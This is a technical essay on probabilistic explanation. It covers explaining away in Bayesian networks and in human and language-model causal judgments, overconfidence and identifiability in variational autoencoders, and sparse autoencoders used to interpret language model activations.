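But a high score doesn't mean that an explanation is probable. In the Asia network, tuberculosis scores 9.7 as an explanation for the abnormal X-ray, near the top of the range labeled "substantial" on a commonly used scale. Its posterior probability is only about 9%, because its prior probability was about 1%. In the disease example, if A's prior probability were 0.01 instead of 0.035 and its posterior were still 0.35, its score would be 53. The method would then select A, even though B would still be almost twice as probable.

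The jumping house gives a more extreme result. An earthquake alone scores 22,026, and so does a truck. "Both an earthquake and a truck" scores 22,027, so it is the most relevant explanation, with a posterior probability of 0.000045. Yuan and colleagues' rule for listing several explanations would not help, because it removes any explanation that scores higher with an added detail. It would remove both single causes and leave only the combination.

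Yuan and colleagues report that, in five small networks, their method gave more concise and intuitive explanations than the other methods they tested. They judged this by their own idea of a good explanation and didn't ask users. The comparison shows that MAP often includes irrelevant variables. It is much weaker evidence that a doctor would be better off with the explanation with the highest Bayes factor.

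They also exclude explanations of the form "A or B", partly because n causes would allow 2ⁿ of them. This is reasonable for a search program, but it rules out the best short description of what happened to the house, which was "one or the other, with equal probability".

### Showing several scenarios

Henrion and Druzdzel's program, which explained Harry's sneezing, presents several scenarios instead of choosing one. The user picks a target, such as "Harry has a cold", and the program prints one list of scenarios in which the target is true and another in which it is false. For each case, it adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios, including those it doesn't print.

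Suppose Harry has sneezed, seen paw prints and heard a dog. The program gives these scenarios:

| Scenario | Harry has a cold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cold, no cat, dog | yes | 0.38 |
| cold, cat and allergy, dog | yes | 0.05 |
| other scenarios with a cold | yes | 0.01 |
| no cold, cat and allergy, dog | no | 0.56 |

The total for a cold is 0.44. The program also explains why one scenario is more probable than another by comparing the events on which they differ. The scenario with only a cold is less probable than the one with only an allergy because having a cold is much less likely than not having one (0.08 against 0.92). The absence of a cat partly offsets this, because it is much more likely than a cat's presence (0.90 against 0.10).

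For the patient with disease A or B, a program of this kind would list both scenarios for B and give their total probability as 0.65. Dividing B into two rows would lengthen the list but wouldn't change which disease ranked as more probable.

The program drops variables that make no difference to the target and groups improbable scenarios that jointly make up less than 15% of their list. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that a medical program should also consider consequences when deciding what to leave out, since a doctor may need to hear about an unlikely scenario in which the patient dies.

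Scenarios are useful when a few of them contain most of the probability, which Henrion and Druzdzel thought was true of many real cases. But the difficult QMR-DT cases often involved several diseases, and Jaakkola and Jordan warn that one can't assume in advance that the probability is concentrated on combinations of only a few diseases. With hundreds of possible causes, the most probable scenario may have a probability of 1%. A list of the top three would then leave out nearly all the probability, though each disease's total probability across all scenarios would still be meaningful.

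### How people judge competing causes

If people were good at explaining away, a program could give only the separate probabilities and leave the rest to the reader. Rehder and Waldmann tested this ability in 48 undergraduates in 2017. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and uses its data.

The students learned about two causes of one effect in economics, sociology or the weather. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. The experimenters chose topics that the students were unlikely to know much about. They also varied the direction of each variable, so some students learned that urbanisation lowers mobility. A diagram of the causes stayed on the screen. The students then used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 11 kinds of question, such as how likely one cause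 was if the effect and the other cause were both present.

The students did explain away, but only a little. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measure the size of the effect as

P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1, C₂ = 0) − P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1, C₂ = 1),

the difference that the second cause makes to the first once the effect is known. For the students, it was about 0.1, or ten points on the slider.

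The students never learned how common the causes were or how reliably they worked, so it is hard to say how large the difference should have been. The 2025 study fitted a Bayesian network to each student's answers, which allows a rough comparison. With the average values from those fits, the probability of one cause should fall 18 points, from 78% when the other cause is absent to 60% when it is present. The students' actual judgments fell by a little more than half that amount. Both papers cite earlier research that also found less explaining away than probability theory requires.

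The students' weak explaining away may be partly reasonable. Suppose two causes each have a prior probability of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8 in a noisy-OR, and the effect has occurred. If nothing else can produce the effect, the first cause should be 45 points less probable when the second is present than when it is absent. If other causes would produce the effect half the time anyway, the difference should be only 12 points. The students' answers suggest that they allowed for unmentioned causes. The slider also started at 50, which may have kept their answers close to the middle.

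When the students knew nothing about the effect, they also judged one cause more likely if the other was present, even though the causes were supposed to be independent. Neither of the points above explains this pattern. Expecting causes to occur together works directly against explaining away. In the mutation sampler, a psychological model, both errors result from limited mental effort. In this model, people start by imagining a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, and then consider only a few variations. In the 2025 study, the model matched the students' answers slightly better than the ordinary Bayesian network did, with a correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.77.

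### Language models on the same questions

Dettki and colleagues gave the same 11 kinds of question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each prompt contained the causal story, one question, and a request for a number from 0 to 100.

| | Correlation with people's answers | Correlation with a fitted Bayesian network | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
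| People | | 0.78 | weak |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 | stronger than people |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 | strongest |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | none |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 | none |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, treating the presence of one cause as evidence for the other. All four models also seemed to use prior knowledge of the subject. In the fitted networks, the two causes differed in strength by at least 0.45 for every language model, compared with 0.12 for the average student.

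The 2026 follow-up tested more than 20 models. Most explained away more strongly than people did and treated the causes as independent. Irrelevant text in the prompt often weakened explaining away, and asking the model to reason step by step largely restored it. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave much the same pattern of answers under every condition.

The questions have no single correct answer, so this doesn't show that the newer models were more accurate than people. The models mostly treated the stated causes as sufficient and gave little weight to unmentioned ones. That produces strong explaining away, which is right only if the list of causes is complete. Dettki and colleagues warn that such reasoning could fail in real situations where uncertainty is unavoidable.

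### What to ask of a correct posterior

In these experiments, people worked from verbal descriptions and never saw a computed posterior, so the results are only indirect evidence about how someone would read one. Still, they give a reason not to rely on the reader to work out the dependence between causes. A doctor who reads that two diseases each have a probability of 50%, and then confirms one, may well lower her estimate of the other by too little. A program with the full posterior can calculate the new probability and show it to her.

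A doctor diagnosing a patient who has disease A or B needs three facts: B has a probability of 65% and A has 35%, the findings don't settle which incidental condition accompanies B, and a test that rules out B would make A certain. The most probable explanation, "A, 35%", correctly describes the same posterior, but she could not work out any of these facts from it.

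## Latent variables learned by deep generative models

In the medical networks, experts chose and named the hidden causes in advance. Deep generative models also account for data with latent variables, but they learn from the data what those variables represent. Such a model can mislead by assigning far too much certainty to each cause, and its latent variables may not correspond to causes at all.

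### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the best-known design, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has three parts. The prior p(z) usually makes the latent variables independent and standard normal. The decoder p(x | z) is a neural network that turns latent variables into a distribution over observations, such as images. The encoder q(z | x) is another network that takes an observation and approximates the posterior p(z | x) over the latent variables. Finding the exact posterior would require an integral over all values of z, which is usually too hard to compute.

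Training adjusts both networks to maximise

L = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is high if the decoder can reconstruct x from latent values drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second term penalises the encoder for departing from the prior. L is related to the probability of the data by

log p(x) = L + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

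L is therefore a lower bound on log p(x), and the last term is the same kind of gap as in the earthquake and truck example.

The encoder computes an approximate posterior for a new observation in one pass, which makes this a form of amortised inference. In Kingma and Welling's main example, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable but no correlations, so the posterior is factorised. They chose this form for simplicity and note that the encoder's posterior need not factorise.

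### Two pumps and one meter

Suppose two pumps feed the same pipe. Let z₁ and z₂ be the amounts by which they run above or below their usual output, in units that give each a standard deviation of 1, and suppose they vary independently. A meter measures the combined deviation,

x = z₁ + z₂ + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.1. Today the meter reads 2.1, and an engineer wants to know which pump is responsible.

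The inverse of the posterior covariance matrix has diagonal entries of 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 and off-diagonal entries of 1/0.1 = 10. Inverting it gives each pump a variance of 11/21 = 0.524 and the pair a covariance of −10/21 = −0.476. Each pump has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.72, and the correlation between them is −10/11, or about −0.91. This negative correlation is explaining away with continuous causes. If the engineer finds that the second pump is running at 2, her estimate for the first should fall from 1 to 0.09. If she finds that the second pump is at its usual output, her estimate for the first should rise to 1.91.

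A factorised posterior can't express this. In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, Margossian and Saul (2023) analyse the factorised Gaussian that minimises the gap to a correlated one. It has the right means, but its variance for each variable is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the correlated Gaussian's inverse covariance matrix. For the pumps this is 1/11, so the reported standard deviation is 0.30 instead of 0.72. Margossian and Saul prove that this solution never overstates the variance of any single variable, and understates at least one if there is any correlation.

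The correct 95% interval for the first pump runs from −0.42 to 2.42. The factorised approximation gives an interval from 0.41 to 1.59, which contains the true value only 59% of the time. *Bend to Mend* (2025) warns that factorised approximations can understate uncertainty in this way more generally.

The figure of 0.30 is the correct standard deviation for either pump when we know exactly what the other is doing. The factorised posterior gives this standard deviation for both pumps, although nobody has inspected either.

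An encoder could report the correct standard deviation of 0.72 for each pump and omit the correlation, but training discourages this. The gap would be 3.89, compared with 0.88 for the overconfident answer, because treating the pumps as independent with those standard deviations puts a lot of probability on totals that the meter reading practically rules out. The same measure gave a better score to certainty about an earthquake than to two correct probabilities of 50%. A more precise meter makes the overconfidence worse. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the correct standard deviation hardly changes, at 0.71, but the factorised one drops to 0.10.

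The factorised posterior isn't overconfident about everything, as these standard deviations show:

| Quantity | Exact posterior | Factorised posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Either pump | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Sum of the two | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Difference between them | 1.41 | 0.43 |

The meter measures only the sum and gives no information about the difference, so the standard deviation of the difference should remain at its prior value of 1.41. The factorised posterior greatly understates this standard deviation and overstates the uncertainty about the sum.

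Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, find the same pattern in linear regression, where the unknowns are the model's weights. If two inputs are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how it is divided between them. A factorised posterior then understates the variance of the individual weights and overstates the variance of predictions for inputs like those in the training data. They also prove that these errors balance, in that the ratios of factorised to exact variance average to 1 along the principal axes of the exact posterior. For the pumps, the ratios are 1.91 for the sum and 0.09 for the difference.

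A small gap does not guarantee that the individual uncertainties are right. Margossian and Saul consider variables that are all equally correlated with each other. As the number of variables grows, the gap per variable approaches zero, but the factorised posterior still underestimates every variance by a constant factor, which is ten if the correlation is 0.9. In their experiments with non-Gaussian posteriors, it underestimated the variances on average but not for every variable.

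### Rotating the latent variables

So far, the model has had the right structure, with one latent variable for each pump. A VAE has to learn its decoder from meter readings, and they do not determine it. Consider a model with two other independent standard normal variables,

x = 1.4·u₁ + 0.2·u₂ + noise.

Since 1.4² + 0.2² = 1² + 1² = 2, it gives x exactly the same distribution as the pump model. The general argument, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use to introduce the problem, is that rotating independent standard normal variables does not change their distribution. A linear decoder with weights W can undo any rotation R, because

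Wz = (WRᵀ)(Rz).

The model with weights WRᵀ and latent variables Rz therefore fits any amount of data exactly as well as the original. These are three of the possible models for the meter, with their exact posteriors for a reading of 2.1:

| Decoder weights | Posterior means | Standard deviations | Correlation | Gap for best factorised posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.72 and 0.72 | −0.91 | 0.88 |
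| 1.4 and 0.2 | 1.4 and 0.2 | 0.26 and 0.99 | −0.52 | 0.16 |
| 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 and 0 | 0.22 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

No number of readings can distinguish between the rows. But a VAE with a factorised encoder maximises L, not the probability of the data, and L is highest in the last row, where there is no gap. The latent variables in that row are the sum and the difference of the pumps' deviations, each divided by √2. The encoder's uncertainties are then correct rather than too small, but neither variable represents a single pump. Unlike a complementary prior, which removed the competition between the causes by assuming that they occur together, this rotation keeps the causes independent and redefines them.

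This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to correct the meter for noise, because all three models put the flow in the pipe at 2 above normal. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), which is about correcting biased measurements, distinguishes whether the data determine a VAE's latent variables from whether they determine the particular quantity one wants. Recovering the true causes would be sufficient for determining that quantity, but it isn't necessary. The engineer's question about the pumps is harder because its answer differs from row to row.

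### Disentanglement without labels

Many researchers hoped that the right training objective would make a VAE find the true factors anyway. Their goal, called disentanglement, was for each latent variable to respond to only one factor in the data, such as an object's size or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data.

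Their theorem extends the rotation argument beyond normal distributions. If two or more latent variables are independent and have a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. Changing a single true factor then changes all the new variables. Combining such a transformation with a suitably altered decoder gives a second model with the same distribution of data, so no algorithm can identify the right one from the data alone. Locatello and colleagues add that disentanglement may still work in practice if a method happens to exploit some structure in real data.

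To find out, they trained six VAE methods on seven sets of images with known factors. They used each method at six strengths of regularisation, which mostly pushes the latent variables to be independent. With 50 random seeds per setting, they trained 12,600 models in total. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so two runs with the same method and strength could get very different scores.

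Measures that need no labels, such as how well a model reconstructs its inputs, didn't reliably identify the good runs. Choosing the settings that had scored best elsewhere did not help much either. This did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when only the seed was new, but in 59.3% on a different set of images and 54.9% when the score was different too. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation that is disentangled by one score may not be by another.

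Even the independence that the methods aim for can be misleading. Most of them made samples from the encoder uncorrelated across the dataset. But people usually read the latent variables from the encoder's mean, not from a sample, and the means became more correlated as regularisation increased, with one method as the main exception.

### Information that fixes the axes

Khemakhem and colleagues showed that a VAE can recover its latent variables if it is also given a variable, u, that changes their distributions, such as a class label or the time of the measurement. The latent variables must be independent of each other for each value of u.

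The pump example shows how this rules out rotations. Suppose the pipe has a branch that takes away a fifth of the second pump's flow, and a second meter beyond it measures z₁ + 0.8·z₂, again with noise of variance 0.1. On some days, the first pump has an unreliable power supply, which raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4. The sum and difference of the pumps' deviations are uncorrelated on ordinary days, but their correlation is 0.6 on the unreliable days. A model that requires independent latent variables on both kinds of day therefore can't use the sum and difference. If the variance of the meter noise is known, the only latent variables left are the two pumps' deviations, though their order, sign and scale remain undetermined.

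Suppose instead that the first pump has a higher average on some days but its variance stays at 1. The sum and difference then have different averages on those days but remain independent, so one can't rule them out from the data. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception holds whenever the latent variables are Gaussian and only their means change. One can then recover the variables only up to a linear mixture.

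For non-linear decoders, their theorem has three main conditions:

- Different latent values must produce different outputs once one ignores the noise.
- Given u, each latent variable must be independent of the others and follow a distribution from a family with k adjustable parameters, such as the normal with its mean and variance.
- With n latent variables, there must be at least nk + 1 values of u, and the parameters must differ between them in linearly independent ways.

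Two normal variables with changing means and variances need five values of u. If some smoothness conditions also hold, the model recovers the latent variables except for their order and a transformation of each one's scale.

In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, the average correlation between the recovered and true variables was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the true variables. The result supports the theory, but the researchers had generated the data to satisfy its assumptions. They later withdrew their claim about discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

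Much of the recent work allows the latent variables to influence each other. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that changes between environments can then identify both the variables and the relationships among them, as long as the model restricts what may change. In *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), the changes come from an agent's actions, which must affect the latent variables in diverse enough ways. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) uses changes in how the variables develop over time.

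These results replace one set of assumptions with another, and some of the new ones are hard to check. *FlexCausal* (2026), which trains a VAE with labels, assumes that no unobserved common cause affects several latent variables and that each variable's noise is additive and non-Gaussian. *TRACE* (2026) makes one condition easier to verify by replacing an abstract requirement of "sufficient variability" with a test of whether the differences between domains are linearly independent. The usual evidence is a simulation with known causes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) reports a clear one-to-one match for the first two of three latent variables in one such simulation.

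*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to research on the internal workings of language models. It argues that evidence usually identifies a class of explanations that fit equally well, and that researchers should state which alternatives remain. One of its examples is a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. Similarly, if the unreliable power supply served both pumps and always raised their variances equally, the sum and difference would remain independent, so the extra data would not help.

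According to Joshi and colleagues, what we can learn about a system depends on what we can do to it. They compare this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until somebody brings a magnet.

### Richer posteriors

Auxiliary information can determine what the latent variables stand for, but it does not stop a factorised posterior from being overconfident. With both meters and both kinds of day, the engineer can learn the correct pump model. On an ordinary day, the exact posterior still has a correlation of −0.94 because the two meters measure nearly the same combination. Its standard deviations are 0.65 for the first pump and 0.71 for the second, but the best factorised posterior gives 0.22 and 0.24.

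An encoder that can represent correlations fixes this. For the pumps, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix gives the exact posterior. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compares approximation methods for regression. In an example with correlated parameters, the full-covariance approximation came very close to the posterior after 10,000 steps, while the factorised one still missed the correlation. The drawback is that a full covariance matrix for 100 latent variables has 5,050 separate entries, while a diagonal one has 100.

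One can also fit the factorised approximation to many resampled versions of the data and combine the results. *Variational bagging* (2025) proves that this restores the missing correlations when the dataset is large. The proof concerns parameters estimated from the whole dataset. Resampling helps little with latent variables that belong to a single observation, such as today's pump outputs, because one meter reading can't be resampled.

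A richer posterior does not fix the axes. With a full covariance matrix, the gap is zero in every row of the table of decoder weights, so training no longer favours any row, even by accident. Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem about training a VAE requires both remedies, because it assumes that the encoder can represent the true posterior and that u varies enough. Their experiments used a factorised encoder, which worked well with the small amount of noise they added.

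Even with both remedies, the engineer with one meter cannot tell which pump is responsible without inspecting one. The most useful report would be that the pumps together are running about 2 above normal, give or take 0.3, and that the reading gives no information about how the excess divides between them.

### Explaining a classifier with latent factors

Latent variables can also explain a model that has none. O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a VAE to describe what an existing image classifier responds to. They divide the latent variables into factors α, which should affect the classifier's output Y, and factors β, which should describe everything else about the images. Training maximises

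I(α; Y) + λ·D,

where I is the mutual information, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. D measures how closely the generated images match real ones, and λ sets its weight.

Mutual information normally measures only association. Here it also measures causal influence, because α and β are independent in the prior and the program computes the image from them and the class from the image. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues stress that the causal interpretation depends on these modelling choices.

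In one experiment, the classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, and the VAE had one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α gradually turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the classifier's output, while the β factors shown in the paper altered properties such as slant and thickness. Methods that highlight important pixels can't separate these effects, because the same pixels carry both the shape and the style of a digit. The method also avoids a weakness of marginal Shapley values, since it changes images in ways the VAE learned from real data instead of combining pixel values that never occur together.

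Another experiment used pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, and a VAE with two α factors and four β factors. Replacing an α factor with a random value lowered the classifier's accuracy significantly, while replacing a β factor made almost no difference. This confirms that training had concentrated the relevant information in α. The researchers did not test whether the factors helped people understand the classifier better, and they say such research is badly needed.

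The factors are independent, but they become dependent once the class is known. Suppose a classifier predicts that a painting will sell if it is beautiful or historically important, and that these properties are independent. Among the paintings it expects to sell, one without historical importance must be beautiful. The class is a collider, like the bell that rings if either coin lands heads. A measure of influence that held β fixed would also count the dependence that the class creates between α and β, whereas I(α; Y) leaves it out. Leaving it out seems sensible if nobody knows whether the learned factors match properties such as beauty, since there is then no particular reason to expect one factor to explain away another.

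The classifier's output serves as auxiliary information, but it only partly determines the axes. Exchanging an α factor for a β factor would usually change I(α; Y), so the objective can separate factors that matter to the classifier from those that don't. But rotating two α factors together changes neither the mutual information nor the distribution of generated images. The two factors in the clothing experiment may therefore jointly capture what the classifier uses without either one representing a meaningful property by itself.

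### Whether latent variables cause the data

Changing α changes the classifier's output, but it is less clear that a latent variable can cause anything outside the program, and arguably it never does. A VAE computes p(x) by averaging p(x | z) over all values of z. This calculation doesn't give z a meaning, so a model could fit the data perfectly even if its latent variables represented nothing.

Another part of the argument is that causes come before their effects, while a representation summarises the state of the world at one moment. An object's centre of mass, for example, summarises the positions of its particles but does not cause them. On this view, earlier physical states cause later ones, and a latent variable can be said to cause the next latent variable only figuratively. There is then no true model to discover, and models can be ranked only by how well they predict.

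A good reply to the sceptic is that z can usefully be regarded as a cause of x, even though the formula doesn't specify causes. Suppose z is an object's position, orientation and velocity, and x is a camera image of it. We can predict the object's future state from z, but we can't predict the future image from x, because a single image doesn't show velocity. In this case z includes important facts about the world that the image leaves out. The sceptic can answer that position and velocity alone don't determine the colour of every pixel, and that in some models, such as image generators that start from pure noise, z describes nothing in the world.

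The reply is convincing for variables whose meaning the modeller has fixed, such as the outputs of two pumps. It does not show that a variable learned by a VAE has such a fixed meaning. Predictive accuracy on passive observations is also not enough to rank models, because the three pump models predict the same meter readings. They differ in what changes when somebody intervenes. Switching off the first pump changes one latent variable in the model with weights 1 and 1, but it changes both the sum and the difference. An engineer who wants to control the flow therefore has a reason to prefer the model with weights 1 and 1, even though no reading taken during normal operation supports it over the others.

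## Sparse autoencoders applied to language model activations

Researchers who study the inside of a language model don't know in advance what the hidden causes are, unlike the engineer with one meter, who knew there were two pumps. There are probably more causes than measurements.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use in their calculations. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can read them, but a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. According to a common hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept relevant to the token. A model can store more concepts than an activation has numbers if only a few concepts are active at a time, which researchers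 call superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so evidence for one concept is partly evidence for another.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network for undoing superposition. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list h, and its decoder turns h back into an approximation of x:

h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d h + b_d.

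ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of h are the latents, and each has a direction, which is a column of W_d. Together the directions form the dictionary. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the autoencoder's weights on many millions of activations to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σⱼ hⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that keeps most latents at zero. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

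O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small with 16,896 latents, of which about 36 were active for an average token. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers look at the tokens that activate it most strongly. O'Neill and his co-authors automated this step by giving ten such tokens, with their context, to GPT-4o, which wrote a short explanation of the latent. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

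Papers in this field usually call the model's concepts "features", although they aren't inputs to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reserves "latents" for the autoencoder's variables, because researchers still have to establish whether these match the model's concepts. As with Wentworth's relabelled network, a latent labelled "French" may not track French.

### Three directions in a plane

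Sparse coding, an older method, uses the same kind of dictionary but has no encoder. For each activation, an algorithm searches for the code h with the lowest loss. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first published by Anthropic in 2024) notes that the method originally treated biological neurons as the hidden factors behind natural images. In work on language models, the neurons are the data and concepts are the hidden factors.

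Two dimensions are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a dictionary has three directions,

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71),

and that they stand for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle". A sentence about a triangle in a red frame activates the first two concepts, so the activation is (1, 1). Two codes reproduce it exactly.

| Code | Active latents | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
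| d₁ + d₂ | 2 | 2λ |
| 1.41·d₃ | 1 | 1.41λ |

The penalty favours the second code, so the explanation is "red triangle", although the sentence doesn't contain one. Demian Till raised this worry in the 2024 post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features?*, using the same red triangle example.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) explains that if the noise is Gaussian, the code with the lowest loss is the most probable one under a prior that favours sparse codes. Sparse coding therefore returns a most probable explanation, as in the diagnostic networks, and its output does not show when a second explanation fits equally well.

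Sparsity helps to determine the code, because rotating a sparse code usually makes it dense, whereas rotating the latent variables of a VAE left their distribution unchanged. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a code with at most k active latents is unique if every set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly independent. Any two of the three directions above are independent, so one can always recover a single active direction. But all three lie in a plane, which makes them dependent, so one can't always recover a pair of active directions.

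A sparse autoencoder also has to learn its dictionary from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

### What a single pass misses

The activation (1, 1) is ambiguous for any method. If only one concept is active, the activation d₃ = (0.71, 0.71) should be unambiguous, but a simple encoder still gets it wrong. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. The results are 0.71 for d₁, 0.71 for d₂ and 1 for d₃, so all three latents are active. Adding up the directions, weighted by these values, gives (1.41, 1.41), twice the original activation.

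Sparse coding avoids this because its latents compete. A typical algorithm starts with h = 0 and repeats the step

h ← shrink(h + η·Wᵀ(x − Wh)),

where W is the dictionary, η is a step size and "shrink" moves every value towards zero. The expression x − Wh is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. In the first step, all three latents rise. As the third grows, less of the activation remains for the other two to match, and the penalty pushes them back to zero. This is explaining away, carried out between entries of a dictionary.

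A threshold in the encoder can imitate explaining away for one input. If latents need a similarity above 0.8, only d₃ is active for (0.71, 0.71). But if the concept is twice as strong, the similarities are 1.41, 1.41 and 2, and all three latents are active again. No other choice of weights works either. The third latent is active when w·x + b is positive. To be inactive whenever only d₁ or only d₂ is present, at any strength, it needs b, w·d₁ and w·d₂ to all be zero or negative. Since d₃ is 0.71·d₁ + 0.71·d₂, w·d₃ is then also zero or negative, so the latent is inactive for d₃ too, at any strength.

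O'Neill and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that an activation has M dimensions and is a linear combination of N concepts, with M < N. Any combination of up to K concepts, but no more, can be active at once, where K is at least 2. The concepts' directions overlap little enough for an ideal search to recover the concepts, apart from their signs, which requires M to be at least about K·log(N/K). Under these assumptions, an encoder with one linear step and one simple non-linear step can't recover all the concepts. The difference between its codes and the best ones is the amortisation gap, which results from amortised inference.

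In the proof, the latent for concept 2 must have the same correct value whether concept 2 is active alone or with concept 1. Because the linear step adds the two concepts' effects, concept 1 must contribute exactly zero to that latent. The same argument applies to every pair of concepts, so the encoder would need N completely separate readings. This is impossible because the encoder's input has only M numbers.

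This is a worst-case result about exact recovery of every possible code. It is compatible with earlier proofs, noted by O'Neill and his co-authors, that similar encoders can recover most codes with high probability if the codes follow a suitable random distribution and training starts close to the right dictionary. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a probabilistic counterpart for concepts that are either on or off. If two concepts' directions overlap without being parallel, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the exact posterior probability of either concept. For example, the evidence for d₁ is its similarity with the activation, minus 0.71 if d₃ is also present, and whether d₃ is present depends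 on a different weighted sum.

### Comparing encoders

O'Neill et al. measured the gap on artificial data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 active concepts at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true concepts and the latents that matched them best. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the ordinary encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary, a search that started from the autoencoder's code did best. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest. Encoders with a hidden layer had a slightly larger advantage with 1,000 concepts and 200 dimensions.

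Their experiment on GPT-2 gave a different ranking. They took 500 latents from each method and scored GPT-4o's predictions with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The median was 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and sparse coding, the method in which latents compete. More complex encoders therefore needn't produce less interpretable latents, which had been a common concern. O'Neill and his co-authors suspect that they trained sparse coding poorly, and its reconstruction error was also the highest of the three. They can't explain why the hidden layer helped so much.

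A fixed encoder also depends on which concepts occurred together in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by leaving some combinations out of the training data. For example, an autoencoder might be trained on concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, then tested on 1 and 3 together. Autoencoders did badly on the new combinations, but a search with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly, so the problem was solvable.

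However, most of the failure came from the autoencoder's dictionary, in which many of the learned directions were wrong. Replacing the encoder with a search, while keeping the same dictionary, left most of the failure in place. A classical method learned better dictionaries when there were few concepts, but it also failed when there were many.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) seems to contradict this. It also keeps a trained dictionary and replaces the encoder with a search, and it finds that this closes much of the gap on activations from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. With the most compressed dictionaries, scores rose by 0.073 and 0.118. But these scores measure how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The code 1.41·d₃ would get a perfect score for (1, 1) even if "red" and "triangle" were the true causes. A search can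 therefore improve the reconstruction considerably while the dictionary still contains the wrong concepts. The search was also about 140 times slower than the encoder.

Vafaii and colleagues tried to improve both parts with a method called BeFOND. It has no encoder, and its latents repeatedly reduce each other's activity when their directions overlap. Its learning rule also compensates for the few chances that rare concepts give the dictionary to improve. On artificial data, BeFOND learned more accurate dictionaries than autoencoders did, and its advantage grew as the directions overlapped more.

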